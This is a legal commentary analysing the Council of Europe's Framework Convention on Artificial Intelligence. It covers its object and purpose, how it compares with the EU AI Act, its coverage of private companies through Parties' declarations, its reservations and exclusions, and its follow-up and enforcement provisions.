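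HUDERIA is non-binding guidance that the Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted in November 2024, and a Party can comply with Article 16 by another method. It could have had a stronger status, because the Zero Draft required Parties to base their methods on a model in an appendix. The appendix then contained only the words "Under development", but Türkiye assumed that the model would be HUDERIA. The final treaty has no such appendix, so a company or public body has to use HUDERIA only if national law or a contract requires it.

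### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI into classes. Article 5 prohibits some practices, including certain forms of social scoring. The Act imposes detailed duties on providers and users of high-risk systems. For some other systems, such as chatbots, it mainly requires transparency, and it places few or no specific duties on the rest.

The Act settles the earlier example by listing high-risk systems, so no risk calculation is needed. The list includes software that identifies suspects from camera footage. It leaves out systems that place ordinary product advertisements but includes those that target job advertisements, because these can affect who gets work.

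Stoyanova argues that the Convention's lack of risk classes does not by itself mean that it offers less protection than the Act, because the Act's high-risk class has exceptions. Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed area such as asylum is not high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system is presumed to meet this condition if it performs a "narrow procedural task", improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work.

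She finds these exemptions hard to apply. For an asylum system, the question is whether the software itself creates a significant risk, not whether a wrong refusal would harm the applicant. Answering it requires separating the software's contribution from the official's, and the Act sets no standard of causation for this. Deciding whether there is a risk to fundamental rights can also require a proportionality test, because some interference with rights is lawful. The Convention's general obligations, by contrast, apply to every AI system within its scope, and a provider cannot escape them by calling its software preparatory.

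The argument is right as far as it goes, but it has several limits:

- Article 6(3) does not exempt systems that profile people, as Stoyanova mentions in a footnote. Software that scores benefit claimants for fraud would normally count as profiling, so an agency could not avoid the high-risk class by describing the scores as preparatory.
- She sets aside the prohibitions in Article 5 of the Act. Here the Act is plainly stricter, since the Convention bans nothing.
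- The Convention has vague thresholds too. Its duties on information and procedural safeguards apply only to systems that "significantly" affect human rights, and the drafters leave each Party to decide which systems those are. Stoyanova herself compares this threshold with the one in Article 6(3).
- A provider that wrongly claims an exemption under the Act is breaking a rule, and a regulator can overrule it. A state that grades a risk too low under the Convention has only misused a discretion, which is much harder to prove.

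Stoyanova's comparison also predates the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, which included postponing the duties on high-risk systems. A delay would temporarily weaken the Act's protection, but it would not strengthen the Convention's own duties.

### Could a Party change nothing?

A government that wants to do nothing could use the explanatory report to justify that choice. According to the report, existing measures can be enough, each Party decides whether to update its rules, and non-binding guidance counts as a measure. A minister could therefore announce that the government has considered the risks of AI and found the current law adequate.

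A Party that already has a detailed AI law may have nothing to add, and making it legislate again would achieve little.

The claim that current law is adequate is much less plausible for a state that has only general laws. Those laws would have to cover everything the Convention requires, including documentation of AI risks, monitoring throughout a system's lifecycle and an independent body to oversee compliance. Ordinary data protection and discrimination laws rarely require anyone to document how an AI system could harm democracy. In their commentary on Article 4, the drafters also expect Parties to check that their existing frameworks are "sufficient and effective" for AI as it develops. Without that check, a government would have no basis for claiming that its law is adequate.

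The more realistic worry is that a Party could change very little. It might issue a circular asking agencies to keep a risk file on each AI system, have an existing regulator read the files, and encourage companies to keep similar files voluntarily. Whether that is enough depends on how far "appropriate" is an objective standard, and the wording of paragraph 2 suggests that it is at least partly objective. But a Party that graded every risk as low would be in breach only if someone could show that its assessment was unreasonable, and the treaty provides no scale for measuring that.

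## What the object and purpose governs: private companies, European Union rules and follow-up

Two later articles of the Convention also use the phrase "object and purpose". In Article 3 it guides what a Party must do about private companies, and in Article 27 it limits the other rules that Parties may apply among themselves. The general law of treaties uses the same phrase to restrict what states may do after signing and which exceptions they may claim. How these rules apply depends on which parts of Article 1 count as the object and purpose, and there are three answers to that question.

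### Which parts of Article 1 count

Stoyanova finds the object and purpose in paragraph 1 of Article 1 alone, while the drafters, in their commentary on the article, find it in paragraphs 1 and 2. The drafters take a wider view in paragraph 29 of the Council of Europe's explanatory report, which deals with private companies. There they treat any mention of the object and purpose as covering all of Article 1, including appropriate measures, the follow-up mechanism and international co-operation.

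This widest reading fits the treaty badly. Article 25 requires the Parties to "co-operate in the realisation of the purpose of this Convention". If co-operation were part of the purpose, this duty would be circular. Grading by risk is also an odd purpose. If two Parties agreed to apply strict rules to every AI system, however harmless, rights would be at least as safe as before, and Article 22 expressly allows wider protection. Yet on the widest reading, the agreement might conflict with the object and purpose because it ignored severity and probability.

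The choice makes little difference for private companies. Paragraph 2 already requires measures to give effect to every provision of the Convention, including the one on companies, so the drafters did not need to repeat that provision there.

The choice of reading matters more when states use the phrase to judge each other's agreements. On the wide reading, a government could defend a lax agreement by pointing out that the agreement grades measures by risk. On the narrow reading, the only test is whether the agreement hinders full consistency with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The narrow reading is better, and it does not weaken paragraphs 2 and 3, which bind the Parties anyway.

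### The dispute over private companies

The Zero Draft of June 2022 covered AI systems whether public or private actors were responsible for them. By December 2023 the negotiators did not agree on this scope, and the draft listed rival options.

The news site Euractiv reported in January 2024 that the United States was leading a group of countries that wanted the treaty to cover only the public sector, unless a state chose to extend it to companies. Press reports named the United Kingdom among the supporters. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted companies covered from the start. Civil society groups agreed with the Commission in an open letter early that year and also opposed blanket exemptions for national security and defence. The accounts of governments' positions come from the press, not published minutes, so they are less certain than the drafts. Still, the final text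 looks like a compromise between the two sides.

Article 3(1) has one rule for the public sector and a looser one for everyone else:

- Under subparagraph (a), each Party "shall apply this Convention" to what public authorities do with AI, and to what private actors do on their behalf.
- Under subparagraph (b), each Party "shall address risks and impacts" from other private actors "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose of this Convention".

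Each Party must also declare, when it signs or ratifies the Convention, how it will carry out the second duty. It can apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors, or take "other appropriate measures". It may amend its declaration at any time.

The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, issued Opinion 303 in April 2024, before the ministers adopted the treaty. It regretted that the text did not treat the public and private sectors equally, and urged the Council of Europe's member states to declare that they would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies in full.

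The Assembly's remedy depends on each state volunteering. The drafters expect Parties that choose other measures to develop their approach as they learn to regulate the private sector. But Parties may amend their declarations, and nothing in Article 3 stops a Party from moving from full application to something weaker.

### The declarations so far

Three of the 21 signatories have made a declaration about companies, according to the Dutch government's database page on the Council of Europe treaty:

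| Signatory | Date | What it will do about private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply Chapters II to VI |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Take "other appropriate measures" |
| European Union | 15 May 2026 | Apply Chapters II to VI by implementing the AI Act |

The other signatories can still declare their choice when they ratify. Bosnia and Herzegovina, however, signed without a declaration in December 2025, according to the database's change log for the Council of Europe treaty, so one was due with its ratification on 28 October 2026. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office lists that ratification without details of any declaration.

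Ukraine's declaration closely follows the wording of Article 3 and names no measure. The drafters wanted the declarations to provide "legal certainty and transparency", but a company would learn from this one only that Ukraine has chosen the looser option.

The EU's declaration is more informative but also limited. It covers private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, while the Convention's lifecycle also includes earlier work such as design and data collection. The AI Act regulates some of that work, for example through its rules on training data for high-risk systems, but much less of it for other systems. Chapters II to VI of the Convention don't make this distinction, so a Party could reasonably ask the EU which of its other laws cover the earlier work on systems that aren't high-risk.

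### One recruitment firm under each declaration

Suppose a private firm ranks job applicants with software trained on past hiring decisions. The software marks down people with a gap in their employment, so it rejects a disproportionate number of women who took time off to raise children.

Subparagraph (a) applies if the firm's client is a ministry, because the drafters include contracts and public procurement among the ways a private actor can act for a public authority. Every Party must then apply the whole Convention. If the client is a bank, whether the Party must do so depends on its declaration.

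Norway would have to apply the same chapters to the bank's applicants as to the ministry's. It would need measures to secure equality, ensure that the software's risks are assessed and documented, and let a rejected applicant contest the decision and complain to an authority. The treaty would not bind the firm directly. Norway could meet many of these requirements through its existing discrimination and data protection law, if that law covers them.

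In the EU, the applicant would rely mainly on the AI Act, which lists recruitment software as high-risk. Once the duties on high-risk systems apply, the firm must tell applicants that it is using the software and have trained people oversee it. An applicant who is seriously affected by the decision can ask for an explanation of the software's role. EU law against sex discrimination also applies. Recruitment is an easy case for the EU's choice because the Act deals with it directly.

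Ukraine would have to address the risk but would not have to apply every article of Chapters II to VI to the bank's applicants. Two women ranked by the same software could therefore have different protection under the treaty, depending on whether they had applied to a ministry or a bank.

### Could a voluntary code be enough?

If Ukraine's only response were a voluntary code of conduct for recruitment firms, paragraph 29 would give the government some support. The drafters write there that the duty "does not necessarily require additional legislation" and that Parties may use "administrative and voluntary measures".

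Under the same paragraph, however, addressing a risk requires appropriate measures, "not merely acknowledging" it. If the firm in the example refuses to sign the code, the state has done nothing about its software. A measure that does not apply to the worst firms is hard to describe as addressing the risk, and harder to reconcile with an aim of full consistency with human rights.

Other treaties would also prevent this. Under the last sentence of Article 3(1)(b), a Party carrying out this duty cannot limit its existing international obligations to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The UN convention on discrimination against women, which the drafters list, requires states to take all appropriate measures against discrimination by "any person, organization or enterprise". A state that had ratified it but had no binding rule against sex discrimination in hiring would already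 have trouble meeting that requirement.

A voluntary code could be enough if it supplements law that already works. For example, if a court or regulator can act against a discriminatory firm, the code might explain how to test software for bias before it harms anyone. The harder cases involve harms that no existing right clearly covers, such as a company's AI system slowly reducing the range of views in public debate. In those cases, a government could rely on voluntary measures for longer, and Article 1 would be almost the only standard for criticising it.

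### The EU's decision and Article 27

On 11 March 2026, the European Parliament consented to the EU joining the Council of Europe treaty, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) followed on 21 April. This EU body consists of ministers from the member states' governments and is separate from the Council of Europe.

Under the decision, the EU will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. The ministers reasoned that the treaty overlaps so much with the Act that joining it could affect common EU rules. In such cases the EU alone has the power to conclude a treaty, so "only the Union should become a party". This is why no EU country has signed in its own name. The treaty still applies to their authorities, because under EU law agreements the Union concludes also bind its member states.

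The word "exclusively" settles a question inside the EU, but it does not reduce the EU's obligations to other Parties, who never agreed to treat compliance with the Act as compliance with the Convention. For instance, Article 5 of the Convention protects fair access to public debate, but the Act contains little on this. The decision also names the EU's more relevant laws on online platforms and political advertising. If all these laws together left a duty under the Convention unfulfilled, the EU would have to change them.

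Under Article 27(2), Parties that are EU members apply EU rules in their relations with each other, "without prejudice to the object and purpose of this Convention" and to its full application with other Parties. The clause currently applies to no EU member, because none is joining the Convention. Its second sentence extends the arrangement to other Parties bound by the same EU rules. These could include Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which adopt much EU law through the European Economic Area.

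Article 27(1) is more general. Parties that already have an agreement on matters in the Convention may keep applying it as long as they do so in a way that is "not inconsistent" with the object and purpose. For example, some trade agreements forbid governments from demanding a company's source code. Two Parties could keep such a rule if it let regulators and courts inspect the code when they needed to. If they read it as barring all inspection, officials might be unable to find out why the recruitment software rejects women, and the other Parties would have a good argument that this reading is inconsistent with the object and purpose.

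Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets a similar limit on later agreements between two Parties. They cannot set aside a provision between themselves if doing so is incompatible with the effective execution of the treaty's object and purpose as a whole.

### Signing, and making exceptions

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention applies before a treaty is in force. A state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, unless that is unduly delayed. Some signatories, including the United States, have not ratified the Vienna Convention, but states widely accept this rule as customary law. A similar customary rule covers the EU, which is not a state.

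Signatories must not defeat the Convention's object and purpose before it enters into force for them. This is the main legal restraint the Convention imposes today, but it is weak because "defeat" is a high threshold. A state that has signed a treaty to return stolen paintings must not burn them, because it could then never perform the treaty. Most AI policies are easier to undo. A signatory that lets its police use an unreliable AI system could stop on the day the Convention enters into force for it. A twenty-year contract that forbids the government from disclosing how a welfare system works would come closer to defeating the purpose, though the state might still be able to cancel it.

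A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes the effect of part of a treaty. Article 34 of the Council of Europe's treaty permits one reservation and no others. Because the treaty settles the question itself, it does not need the fallback test in Article 19 of the Vienna Convention, which bars reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose.

The permitted reservation is for federal states such as the United States, Canada and Switzerland. They may accept the obligations in a way that respects the division of power between their central and regional governments, provided that the Convention applies to the central government. On matters where the regions cannot be made to legislate, the central government only has to inform the regions of the provisions, recommend that they adopt them and encourage action. If a US state controlled the relevant employment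 law, the federal government could meet this part of its duty towards the recruitment firm's applicants by writing to the state. No signatory has made the reservation so far.

Article 34 also limits what Parties can declare about companies. Under the Vienna Convention, a statement's effect determines whether it is a reservation, whatever its author calls it. A "declaration" that a Party would do nothing about private AI would be a reservation because it would try to remove the duty in Article 3(1)(b). Article 34 forbids such a reservation, so the other Parties would not need to argue about the object and purpose.

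### Security, defence and research

Paragraph 1 of Article 1 refers to AI activities without exception. Article 3 then takes three areas wholly or partly out:

- **National security.** A Party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. It may still choose to. The clause assumes that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.
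- **National defence.** These matters fall outside the treaty altogether. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's own Statute, which has excluded defence from its work since 1949.
- **Research and development.** The Convention does not apply to work on systems that nobody has yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

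The exclusions therefore make the aim narrower than its wording suggests, but they have limits. If a police force and an intelligence agency buy the same face recognition software, the treaty covers ordinary police work even when it does not cover the agency's use. The drafters also write that a system that leaves the laboratory must in principle comply with the Convention, including in how its makers designed and developed it. Once a company sold the product, it could not use the research exclusion to shield a biased training process.

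National security is the most worrying of the three. The Convention creates no body that can overrule a government that applies the label too freely. Other human rights law still applies to secret surveillance, and someone in a Council of Europe member state may be able to take a case to the European Court of Human Rights. But that person would lose the AI-specific protections, such as the duty to document risks, which might have helped to prove the case.

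### Paragraph 3: follow-up and co-operation

International co-operation, one of the two parts of paragraph 3, did not appear in Article 1 until the March 2024 draft, at the end of the negotiations.

The Conference of the Parties is responsible for follow-up. Under Article 23, it can discuss problems with the Convention, recommend how to interpret and apply the text, consider amendments, help settle disputes and hold public hearings. It will write its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the Convention's entry into force.

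Reporting is the firmest part of the follow-up arrangements. Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference on what it has done to give effect to both parts of Article 3(1), first within two years of becoming a Party and periodically after that. If Ukraine ratifies and keeps its declaration, it would then have to name the "other appropriate measures" it has not yet specified. How much detail it must give depends partly on the reporting format, which the Conference has not yet chosen.

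Article 25 requires Parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This includes risks that arise in research, even though research is largely outside the treaty's scope. If Norway's regulator found the fault in the recruitment software, it could warn other countries where the firm operates. The article also encourages Parties to help states outside the treaty follow its terms and join it.

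The Conference's rules could decide who most influences how the treaty is interpreted. The Council of the European Union wants the EU to have 27 votes, one for each member state. If all 20 other signatories joined with one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of the 47 votes, a majority of about 57%. Since the EU plans to carry out the treaty through the AI Act, it might well favour recommendations that match the Act.

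The other Parties can refuse, because the rules need consensus. If they do, the European Commission is to propose that the member states join alongside the EU, as Parties in their own right. These 27 new Parties could together have the same number of votes, so a refusal might gain the others little.

No body under the treaty, including the Conference, can fine a Party or order it to change its law. Article 29 requires Parties in dispute to seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and no court has automatic jurisdiction. The treaty also gives individuals no way to complain to the Conference. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported commentators' criticism that the treaty lacks enforcement mechanisms and creates loopholes.

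Suspension, the usual response to a serious breach of a treaty, would do little good under the AI Convention. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention can allow other parties to suspend a treaty when one of them violates a provision essential to its object or purpose. But a government that suspended the AI Convention because its neighbour's welfare system was unlawful would only release itself from duties that mostly protect its own population.

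Enforcement is more likely to come from inside each country. Article 26 requires every Party to have one or more independent and impartial bodies to oversee compliance, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A national regulator could fine the recruitment firm or order it to stop using the software, if domestic law allowed. The article doesn't specify which powers are "necessary", so one Party might settle for a regulator that can only publish reports, while another might let its regulator take a product off the market.
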